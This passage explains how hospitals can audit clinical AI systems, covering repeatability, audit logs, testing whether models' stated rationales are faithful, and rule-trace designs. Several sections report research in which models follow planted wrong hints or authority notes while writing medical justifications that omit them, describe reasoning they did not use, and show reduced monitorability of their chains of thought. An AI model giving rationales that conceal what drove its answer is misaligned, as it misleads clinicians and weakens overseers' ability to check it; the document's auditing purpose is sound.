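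Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are right, so different wording needn't mean different content. When the researchers changed the calculations so that batching no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also slowed the calculations. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

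The differences can matter more when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the software always picked the most probable token.

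When a hospital uses a supplier's hosted model, the supplier may update the model or the software around it without changing the name, so that a re-run tests a different system. A dated name, such as the "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17" that Wu and colleagues report, helps only while the supplier keeps that version available. Once the supplier withdraws it, nobody can do the re-run, and the stored output is the only remaining evidence. The San Diego team ran an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a virtual machine in its own private cloud. A hospital with that arrangement can keep a copy of the model and its software for as long as it likes.

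One re-run is weak evidence. For the ward patient, the auditor could repeat the call 20 times and count how often the model returns "low". If it returns "low" 18 times, the stored advice was typical of the system. If it never does, the auditor should look for an altered record or a changed model, but can't conclude that there was one, because a model that returns "low" 10% of the time on this input has about a 12% chance of never returning it in 20 runs.

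### Repeated answers in San Diego

In Noori and colleagues' pilot in San Diego, repeatability varied with the question. Over three months, the hospital used the Llama model to help report SEP-1, an all-or-nothing measure of sepsis care that takes 63 steps to calculate from a patient's chart. The model was needed for 48 of the 60 patients, and MedLog recorded 3,766 calls across 17 questions. On each run, the model answered one question seven times about the same section of the notes, and the system took the majority answer.

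To measure agreement, the researchers compared all 21 possible pairs of the seven answers. If six answers are "yes" and one is "no", 15 pairs agree, or 71%. If the split is five to two, 11 pairs agree, or 52%. Because one differing answer lowers the figure so much, an average of 88.4% could mean that all seven answers matched for about six patients in ten and that one answer differed for each of the rest.

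| What the model had to determine | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient was pregnant | 100% |
| Whether the patient refused treatment | 98.9% |
| Where the patient went on discharge | 98.9% |
| Whether the patient was in a clinical trial | 98.8% |
| Whether a note showed that the patient had already left | 90.0% |
| Whether the patient had severe sepsis | 88.4% |
| Whether the patient had an infection | 86.4% |

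Average agreement across all questions was 95.4%, and the answers were unanimous for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. Agreement was highest where the answer was written in the chart and lower where the model had to interpret a note. For example, a patient's discharge destination is often written down, but to decide whether the patient has already left, the model must distinguish leaving the hospital from moving to another ward or going for a scan. On that question, its answers were not all the same for 36.6% of patients.

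These figures compare answers within a single run, so an auditor can't use them to determine whether the model would give the same answer six months later on another server. A report should also store all seven answers, because the majority vote alone doesn't show how close the result was. A four-to-three vote on severe sepsis is a good reason to have someone read the chart.

Noori and colleagues measured agreement here, not accuracy. All seven answers could be wrong if the section of the notes that the model received left out the infection. BEACON, the early-warning model in Bern, is more worrying. Its decision trees should give the same score whenever they receive the same numbers, so a re-run would repeat its low scores for patients with old lactate results. An auditor who checked only for repeatability would find nothing wrong. A repeatable answer also doesn't show that the model's stated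 reasons are the real ones.

### Private data in the store

Storing enough to re-run a decision means keeping a lot of private information about staff as well as patients. For example, the ward report shows that a particular doctor accepted the advice two and a half minutes after it appeared. Noori and colleagues recommend replacing names with pseudonymous identifiers, limiting access by job role and recording who reads the log.

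Pointers reduce the number of copies of patient data, but the source can change. The ward report therefore copies short values such as the lactate. For scans and other large files, Noori and colleagues suggest content-addressed references, which identify a file by its content instead of its location. If somebody replaces the scan, the new file won't match the reference.

A hash can also reveal the data it was made from. There are only a few hundred plausible lactate values with one decimal place, so if a lactate value is hashed by itself, anyone who has the hash can find the value by hashing each candidate until one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random string to the value before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

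ClinGuard separates envelopes from full records, so a hospital could delete a patient's data without breaking the links in the hash chain. The hospital would delete the full record when its retention period ends and keep the envelope, which takes up about 500 bytes. An auditor could still verify the chain and tell that a record had existed and when, but not what it contained.

Keeping the log outside the medical record for privacy, as pointers allow, can remove it from the records that US patients have a legal right to see. Yet Noori and colleagues also suggest giving patients a record of AI's part in their care along with their other health data. A hospital that keeps its log separate should decide at the same time how patients can obtain the entries about them.

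### How much to keep

A hospital can keep the full trace of every call, a random sample of traces, or only the traces of calls that showed some sign of danger.

| Policy | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Investigating any patient and comparing any groups | Nothing the system logged, but it creates the largest store of private data |
| Sampled | Estimating how the system performs overall | Most individual patients, and most cases in small groups |
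| Risk-triggered | Investigating dangers that the system or staff noticed | Dangers that nobody noticed |

Keeping only a sample of records can leave too few from a small group to measure the model's error precisely. In the New York data on missed appointments, only 2,122 records were for evening appointments, where far more patients failed to attend than the model had predicted. A sample of one record in a hundred would have left about 21 of these. The margin of error on the no-show rate would then be about 21 percentage points either way, almost as large as the 27-point gap between the predicted and actual rates. A sample of one in a thousand would have left two. A hospital that knows which groups are small can keep all of their records, but it has to identify those groups beforehand.

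The risk-triggered software in the Ho Chi Minh City pilot wrote a record only when the model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%. Noori and colleagues could study false alarms with these records, but a patient who got worse while the model's estimate stayed at 40% would have had no record. In Bern, where MedLog recorded about 1,000 predictions for each admission, a log that kept only the alarms would have dropped most of the low scores that revealed BEACON's problem with old lactate results.

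Storage space may be a weaker reason for deleting traces than it seems, at least for systems that handle only text. In ClinGuard's load tests, each proposed action used about 16,000 tokens over three or four calls to the model, or about 65 kilobytes at roughly four characters a token. A ward system that made 1,000 assessments a day, each using that much text, would fill about 24 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scans and continuous monitor readings take far more space and probably push a whole hospital's log towards terabytes a day.

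Noori and colleagues suggest full tracing during pilots and after major updates, with sampled or risk-triggered tracing the rest of the time. For the ward system, it would be better to keep a compact report of every call for as long as the medical record, and full traces long enough to cover most complaints. When it deletes traces, the hospital could keep a random sample and any linked to an alarm, an override or a complaint. It should also keep the traces of patients the model rated low risk who went to intensive care within a day or two. The software can identify these patients from admission records before it deletes anything.

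## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A model's rationale, the reasons it states for its output, can be misleading even if nobody has altered the decision report. In the ward patient's report, the model rated the risk "low" and wrote "recent lactate is only mildly raised". The lactate may have led to that rating, but so may something the rationale doesn't mention, such as another doctor's note calling the patient stable.

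Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale names what actually produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for it:

- each stated reason affects the answer
- the answer depends on the stated reasons, and the model did not simply produce them to justify an answer it reached some other way
- the rationale leaves out no important cause
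- the reasoning is sound

Soundness is an odd requirement, since a model could reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't a strict requirement. The other three requirements concern cause and effect, so a clinician can't judge them by reading the rationale, however sensible it sounds. Someone has to change the input or the reasoning and run the model again.

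### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A model's chain of thought can leave out what drove its answer, though people often treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues describe early evidence of this from a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

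Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its own reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

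They also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one algebra problem, the model had correctly taken 24% of 30% to get 7.2%. After the researchers' software changed the 24% to 20%, the model continued to 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. The written reasoning clearly affected that answer. On most of the tasks, though, larger and more capable models depended less on what they had written.

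One explanation is that a model calculates many things in parallel, while its text has to present one step after another. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers examined the model's internal calculations and found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table of sums. When they asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

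Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical ones, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's decision. The medical sample is small, but a hospital could easily make the same assumption when it buys a system that "shows its reasoning". The problem affects newer models too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect problems by reading its reasoning, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

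### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's rationale omits a cause of its answer by adding a cause themselves. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question was then repeated with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

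| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Developers train these models to do what users tell them, so it is not very surprising that the models followed the hints. Their explanations were unfaithful, though, because they usually gave medical reasons for answers the models had taken from the hints.

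Claude's 51% covers all the wrong hints, including the 20% it didn't follow, where an explanation might mention the hint in order to reject it. Among the hints Claude did follow, the share it mentioned could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 64%. The detection software looked for particular phrases, so it may also have missed subtle mentions.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the test of answer position and found almost no effect. When earlier examples all had B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B for only 1–2% of new questions. A weakness in one model may not exist in another, so an auditor has to test the system the hospital uses.

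Doctors sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established fact, though they would not write "the answer is B" in a patient's chart. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested something closer to this copied error by adding either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was right to 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the assertion. Two open-weight models were more susceptible to both.

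The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 points when it came from the patient. A senior doctor's outdated note that the ward patient is "stable" could therefore be a powerful hint.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked a subset of 1,153 questions to see where the models mentioned the false information. The two open-weight models mentioned it in 81–98% of their chains of thought. In their final responses, which are what a doctor would normally read, models mentioned it in 7% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of information. GPT-5.4's provider withholds the full chain of thought, and the model mentioned the bare assertion in only 13% of its responses.

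An auditor should count a failure to mention a hint as unfaithful only if the hint changed the answer. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the fabricated claim. In most of the latter responses, there was no influence to disclose.

A hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such chains of thought from the smaller open-weight model, cut each off at several points and attached the beginning to the same question without the hint. The model then completed each version 30 times. It typically needed about a third of the reasoning to give the wrong answer half the time when the hint had been a fabricated claim, and about 72% when it had been a bare assertion. The hint had apparently shifted the reasoning well before the answer, though the experiment had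 no comparable chains from questions without a hint.

A hospital that can't obtain a model's chain of thought loses a useful way to detect answers influenced by something outside the clinical evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model look for such answers. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 78% of the influenced ones by reading an open-weight model's chain of thought, but at most 32% by reading any model's response, which is all the ward patient's auditor would have. The 78% is probably an overestimate, because the checking model's instructions described patterns that the researchers had found in the same data.

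### Removing a cited finding

Another test removes a finding that the rationale cites and runs the model again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 licensing-exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. Software then deleted one concept at a time from the question. The score for an answer is:

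$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when the software removed them.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and used to have an alcohol problem. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the most likely finding from further tests. It chose a low parathyroid hormone level, which fits the genetic condition DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts.

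| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Unusual physical features (jaw and palate) | Same |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues describe the two concepts that made no difference as after-the-fact justifications. But two of the three that changed the answer, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are the model's own conclusions, not findings in the case. The example doesn't explain what the software deleted for these two, so it is hard to know what the changed answers mean. Of the three concepts that describe the baby or her mother, only the heart defect changed the answer.

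The lithium and the jaw and palate findings may also have influenced the answer. Lithium in pregnancy is associated with a defect of the tricuspid valve, which was one of the other options. If the model treated the lithium as evidence against its answer, removing it would make that answer more likely. The jaw and palate findings may have supported the diagnosis even though the heart defect was enough by itself.

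Such overlap can mislead the test completely. Suppose a system looks at a patient who has both a high lactate and a low blood pressure, and treats any missing value as normal. Whether it needs one of these findings or both to call the patient high risk, it uses both, but the scores are opposite:

| Rule for "high risk" | Lactate removed | Blood pressure removed | Both removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
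| Either finding is enough | High | High | Low | 0 out of 2 |
| Both findings are necessary | Low | Low | Low | 2 out of 2 |

An auditor can find this overlap by removing findings two at a time. Five findings make ten pairs, so this is feasible, but it could miss overlap among three findings. The model may also have more than one internal route to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one route, another can take over.

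Removing a finding can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the finding. Bolla and colleagues report that wrong answers scored higher on average (0.398) than correct ones (0.212), which they call a correctness paradox. This may be because models are often unsure of the answers they get wrong, and an uncertain answer can flip after almost any edit. That seems more likely than models explaining themselves better when they are wrong.

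Suppose a model gives one answer with probability *p* and another the rest of the time. Two runs on the same question will then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 9.5% for a nearly certain model (*p* = 0.95) and 42% for a less certain one (*p* = 0.7), so the test would give the uncertain model a score of about 0.42 even if the software removed nothing. This assumes the software picks tokens with some randomness. Without randomness, a small change in wording could still change the answer when the two answers are almost equally likely.

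The researchers also counted how often each model's answer changed after harmless edits. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail.

| Model | Answer changed when a cited concept was missing | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
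| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a supposed reason for it. One can't subtract one column from the other, because rewording alters far more text than deletion does, and at least one reworded version lost clinical detail by turning the cleft palate and small jaw into "distinct facial features". Still, the table suggests that much of the 23.3% might be noise.

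The right control is to remove an uncited passage of about the same length. If this changes the answer 20% of the time and removing a cited finding changes it 23% of the time, the auditor has learned very little from the rationale. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes a different precaution by testing only reasoning that led to a correct answer. This excludes failures at the task, but a model can still be unsure of an answer that happens to be right.

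Afolabi and colleagues ran a more precise removal test. Each reasoning step had to include an exact quotation from the question, so the software could black out those words. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. For all three models, blacking out a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but ChatGPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, and for the other two models the difference could be chance. Uncertain answers that flip easily might explain the pattern just as well.

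### Editing the clinical facts

Researchers can also change a fact rather than delete it, then check whether the reasoning and the answer change. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on four sets of medical questions. Software made edits such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or a child's age to an elderly person's. When it changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug.

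The researchers had stored the chain of thought for 11 of the models, so they could sort those results into four groups. The paper gives the 72.9% and 2.9% figures directly, and the other two follow from its total of 10.5% for reasoning that mentioned the change.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning did not mention the new fact | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |

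Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician saw a clear change to the correct answer, and for none did both see one. So in most cases the answer did not need to change. A short rationale can also reasonably omit a fact that makes no difference, since even Barez and colleagues require it to name only the important causes. The 72.9% figure therefore does not prove that the reasoning was false that often.

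The mountain sickness case is worse because the rationale discussed a word that had been removed from the question. An auditor can catch this kind of error by comparing the rationale with the stored input, without knowing how the model works. The 16.6% group also matters because the edit changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned the edit.

A word search could miss reasoning that described a change in different words, such as "a longer course of illness" for "chronic". Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the meaning, and the average rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. Individual models ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to about 96% for BioMistral-7B. The study has no figure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers kept only those models' answers.

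Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by deleting steps, reordering them or replacing an important word. Accuracy barely changed, staying within 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The models could still see the original question, so they may have solved it again. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the final answer. "Unfaithful" would be a stronger charge, because it would require the reasoning to misdescribe whatever did drive the answer.

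The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that changed after an edit, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one case, the patient had signs resembling sepsis, and changing the patient's age or sex led the model to treat the case as non-urgent. This would be a serious finding for a ward system whether or not the model's rationale was faithful.

### Agreement between runs and between models

A hospital that asks a model the same question several times, or asks two models, may still need to do this work, because agreement doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is good. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model gave the same answer, the lower it scored on the removal test (a correlation of −0.466). They conclude that a model may be repeating a stable shortcut.

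The correlation is weak support for that, because a consistent answer is also less likely to flip by chance. The warning still holds, because a model that always follows the senior doctor's note will give the same rating every time, and so will one that always uses the lactate. The auditor can't tell the two models apart by counting matching answers.

Agreement between models has the same weakness. Across the 15 pairs of Bolla and colleagues' six models, paired models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 1/9, or 11%.

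The low overlap between models may be only weak evidence that they reached the same answers for different reasons, because a single model's own lists overlapped by only 3–13% when it answered the same question repeatedly. A model can choose different findings each time or describe the same finding in different words. Either way, an auditor who asked the same question again would get a different list of reasons.

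### From exam questions to the ward

All of these medical results come from multiple-choice questions. An exam question is a short case whose author has already picked out the relevant facts. The ward system reads a chart with old results, missing values and contradictory notes. With such a chart, a model might depend more on its written reasoning, or it might find more shortcuts.

A changed answer is also easier to detect when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. If the ward system's paragraph goes from "low risk" to "low risk, but repeat the lactate", somebody has to decide whether the advice has changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds no faithfulness test that is part of a wider clinical assessment and also covers both free-text answers and records that build up over time. It also cautions that a changed answer after an edit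 doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested are also small by current standards, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The newest model in any of the four medical studies is GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A hospital can't assume that the 23.3% or the 72.9% holds for its own system, where either figure could be higher or lower.

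### When the reasoning does matter

Some researchers think that results like these make chain of thought look worse than it is. Their main argument is that a model has to use its written steps when it can't do the task without them. Lanham and colleagues' model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without written reasoning, so it had little need for the steps. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%, and its answers usually depended on the steps.

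Many medical exam questions resemble the science questions. A model that has learned which drug prevents mountain sickness doesn't need to work it out, so deleting its reasoning should make no difference. If the ward system had to calculate hourly urine output, adjust it for the patient's weight and compare it with a limit, the written numbers might matter more. Bolla and colleagues' scores did rise with question difficulty, though uncertainty could also produce that pattern.

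A task's design can also make a model rely more on the reasoning it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) split questions into smaller ones, which a model answered separately before combining the results. The final answer then depended more on the stated reasoning than with an ordinary chain of thought. A developer could have the ward system assess circulation, infection and kidney function separately before it rates the overall risk, but would still have to test whether the rating used those assessments.

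A model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, Lanham and colleagues' model gained only one percentage point from reasoning, but its answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except algebra. An auditor therefore can't assume the reasoning is faithful just because a task seems hard.

A second defence is that doctors don't always know or report their own reasons either. Barez and colleagues reply that people can check a doctor's reasons against other evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal calculations in a way they can't inspect a doctor's thinking. They add that training can teach a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning while it does something else. The comparison with doctors is fair up to a point, but it is a reason to check the stated reasons of both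 doctors and models.

Even an unfaithful rationale can be useful if it contains claims that somebody can check. "Recent lactate is only mildly raised" contains two claims, that the lactate was measured recently and that it is only mildly raised. The report supports the second, but the sample was nine hours old. A doctor who checks both will learn that the patient needs a new sample, even if the model based its rating on the blood pressure. But a rationale full of true statements may also persuade the doctor to accept advice that the model based on something other than those statements.

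### Testing the ward system

The hospital can combine these methods to test the system it has bought. It needs a set of cases with complete traces. It should run the test on a copy of the system whose output no clinician can see. One reasonable procedure would be:

1. Select 50 cases that cover all the risk levels, and have clinicians write down in advance which edits should change the rating.
2. Run each case 20 times without edits to find out how much the rating varies by itself.
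3. Remove each finding that the rationale cites, one at a time, and run the case 20 times.
4. Remove an uncited piece of text of similar length, and run the case 20 times.
5. If no single removal makes a difference, remove the cited findings in pairs.
6. Change the values of cited findings as well as removing them, since a missing result can itself affect the rating.
7. Add a note with a false assessment, such as "reviewed by consultant, low risk" for a patient who is clearly ill, then one with a true assessment. Check whether the rating follows the note and whether the rationale mentions it.

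If each rationale cites three findings, steps 2 to 4 take 5,000 runs, or five days' work for a system that makes 1,000 assessments a day. For the ward patient, the results might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the case | "Low" ratings in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Without the lactate | 9 |
| Without the creatinine, which the rationale doesn't cite | 17 |
| With a lactate of 6.0 | 2 |
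| With the original lactate, but a sample 24 hours older | 18 |

The lactate value clearly matters here, as the rationale says. If removing it had no real effect, a drop from 18 to 9 would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests, whereas a drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance. But the rating doesn't change when the sample is a day older, so the test gives no evidence that the sample's age affected the rating, and the word "recent" in the rationale is misleading.

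An auditor who tests many findings should treat any single result with caution. Fifty cases with three cited findings each make 150 comparisons, and one or two are likely to pass a 1-in-100 threshold by chance. The average difference between the effects of removing cited and uncited text is a safer measure of the whole system. Individual cases are still worth reading, especially those where the rating followed a false note that the rationale didn't mention.

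The test also can't prove that a rationale is complete. It can show that the lactate and one planted note affected the rating, but the model may also have used something in the chart that nobody thought to change.

### Wording the rationale field

The ward report currently has a field called "reason", which implies more than anybody knows. A more accurate version would separate the model's text from the evidence about it:

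```
"stated_rationale": {
  "text": "recent lactate is only mildly raised",  // model
  "effect_on_rating": "not_tested",                // system
  "test_id": null                                  // system
}
```

The wording on the doctor's screen matters at least as much. Each of these phrases needs different evidence:

| Wording | What the hospital needs before using it |
|---|---|
| "The input included a lactate of 2.8, sampled at 05:02" | The system's record of the input |
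| "The model's stated rationale is that recent lactate is only mildly raised" | The stored output |
| "Without the lactate, the rating was low in 9 of 20 runs instead of 18" | Repeated runs on this patient's case, with a control |
| "Low risk because recent lactate is only mildly raised" | Evidence that both the value and its age affected the rating, and that no other important cause is missing |

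The hospital will almost never have the evidence for the last of these. A sensible default wording would be: "The model generated this rationale. It may not be why the system gave this rating. Check the facts in it against the chart." If the rating comes from fixed rules, the hospital can use firmer wording, because software can record which rule produced the rating.

After testing the system, the hospital can change the status to "tested" and link to the results, including the model version, the number of cases and the figures for the control. When the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes the prompt, the software should reset the status to "not_tested" until somebody repeats the test.

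## Recording reasons that can be checked: rule traces and source links

Testing a language model's stated reasons takes thousands of runs and still can't prove that they are complete. A hospital can avoid much of this work by using explicit rules instead of the model to choose the recommendation. The software keeps a record, called a rule trace, of which rule it applied to which facts. A complete trace gives the actual reason for the recommendation, because the software had no other way of reaching it.

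### From observed values to a permitted action

Suppose the hospital writes four rules for patients who may have a serious infection. The rules and thresholds here are invented. Applied to the ward patient's data at 14:02, they would produce this trace:

| Step | Facts | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate sampled at 05:02, rules applied at 14:02 | A lactate result more than six hours old is out of date | No current lactate |
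| 2 | Temperature 38.6 °C, upper blood pressure 94 mmHg | A temperature of at least 38 °C with an upper pressure of 100 or less is a warning sign | Warning sign present |
| 3 | Conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | Without a current lactate, a patient with a warning sign can't be rated | Risk "cannot_assess" |
| 4 | Conclusion of step 3, list of permitted actions | If a rating needs a current lactate, recommend the listed actions for obtaining one | Take a new sample and have a doctor review the patient |

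Clinicians approve the list of permitted actions beforehand. If giving fluids isn't on the list, the software can't recommend it, whatever the facts.

The report would store each step as system-recorded data. Step 1 might look like this:

```
{
  "rule": "lactate-age",                        // system
  "rule_version": "3",                          // system
  "premises": {
    "collected_at": "2026-03-12T05:02:00Z",     // system
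    "rules_applied_at": "2026-03-12T14:02:07Z", // system
    "limit_hours": 6                            // system
  },
  "fired": true,                                // system
  "conclusion": "no_current_lactate"            // system
}
```

An auditor can repeat the subtraction and work out what would have changed the result. For example, the auditor can tell that the first rule wouldn't have fired with a sample from 09:00, without running the system repeatedly. But the auditor can't tell from the trace whether six hours is the right limit.

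The software should also record rules it tested but that did not fire, so an auditor can tell them apart from rules it never tested.

A language model can still affect the input or output of such a system. If it reads the notes to supply a fact, such as "no recent surgery", that premise is model-stated and needs to be labelled as such. If it turns the conclusions into a paragraph, it can add a remark that no rule produced. Fixed templates prevent such additions but make the prose stiff.

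### A rule engine for three infections

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) tested a larger system of this kind in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*. An existing program compares a patient's data with a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts that links diseases to their typical findings. Their new engine applies rules to that program's output for dengue, malaria and influenza.

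For each finding, the engine separately records whether anybody measured it, how much of the data needed to represent it is present, and how closely it matches the disease on a scale from 0 to 1. One patient's blood was unusually concentrated, a warning sign in dengue, which gave a match of 1. A low white cell count, which is typical of dengue, had a match of 0, and the engine kept this as a negative finding rather than missing data. The record had no result for either of two confirmatory tests, so the engine could recommend one, but only if its policy listed that test for dengue.

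Das and colleagues used six public data sets with 11,289 patients. Each patient had one trace per disease, 33,867 in all. To test the validator, the program that checks finished traces, they took 90 traces from 30 patients and planted five faults in each, one at a time. They emptied the list of facts, inserted a false fact, or named a rule, source file or action that didn't exist. The validator caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. A program can find these faults by looking things up, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the validator would catch subtler errors.

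A second experiment is more useful for designing reports. Das and colleagues changed only how the engine handled incomplete evidence. The altered version treated partly recorded findings and findings with a match of 0 as missing, like findings nobody had measured. The recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 traces, and 10 urgent reviews disappeared.

Replaying the rules showed that every change came from treating partly recorded evidence as unobserved. In 10 dengue traces, the partly recorded finding was concentrated blood, which had led the original engine to recommend an urgent review. Once the finding counted as unobserved, the urgent-review rule couldn't fire, and a milder rule recommended rest and drinking fluids instead. A badly designed report could lose the ward patient's urine output in the same way, since it was recorded for only four of the last twelve hours.

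A smaller change, which only removed the "partly recorded" label, altered the text of all 90 reports but none of the recommended actions. A hospital testing a software update should therefore compare the actions as well as the reports.

Das and colleagues claim only structural auditability, meaning that someone can follow the path from the data to the action. They don't claim that the actions were clinically correct, and they didn't test whether the 10 lost reviews would have helped anyone. They took the diagnostic scores and match values from the earlier program as given, so if that program had wrongly calculated a match of 1, the trace would accurately record that the rule fired but wouldn't reveal the error.

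The traces are also incomplete. Some steps keep at most eight findings, and one type of step omits a condition that its rule tested, so an auditor can't always reproduce a step from the trace alone. In 0.7% of 1.7 million rows of evidence, one sheet marked a finding as observed while another marked it as missing or gave it a conflicting status. The engine reads the first sheet, but other software that relied on the second could make the same mistake that removed the urgent reviews.

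### Checking the rules before anyone uses them

Developers have written clinical rules in formal languages for decades. In Arden Syntax, one of the earliest, a rule triggers an action when the data meet simple conditions. The Guideline Interchange Format represents a guideline as a flowchart. HL7's Clinical Quality Language can express conditions about time, such as a lactate sampled within the past six hours. Software can check rules in these languages for faulty syntax and, at least in part, for the wrong type of data. But none of the languages provides a way to check whether a rule uses an appropriate kind of evidence, according to *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026).

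The rule language in AnFiSA, a program that sorts genetic variants, adds a check that each rule uses the kinds of evidence it should. The author of a rule labels it with those kinds, and a dictionary classifies more than 100 measures in the same terms. In one example, the label calls for evidence about a single variant, but the condition tests a score for a whole gene, so the validator rejects the rule before any data is processed.

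On the ward, a label could require system-recorded evidence. The validator would then reject a rule that lowered the risk whenever the model stated 90% confidence. But Bouzinier and colleagues require only one measure in a rule to match each label, so a rule that combined the lactate with the model's stated confidence would pass. They chose this lenient test because some legitimate rules mix kinds of evidence, and a stricter test would raise too many false alarms. Their language also doesn't support reasoning about time, so other software would first have to calculate how old the lactate result was.

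AnFiSA applies its rules in a fixed order, and the first one whose condition is true decides the outcome. In a demonstration, one set of rules reduced 5.6 million variants to 55. The condensed trace for one of the 55 lists 13 tests that returned false before the fourteenth selected it. This trace is a good model for recording rules that did not fire.

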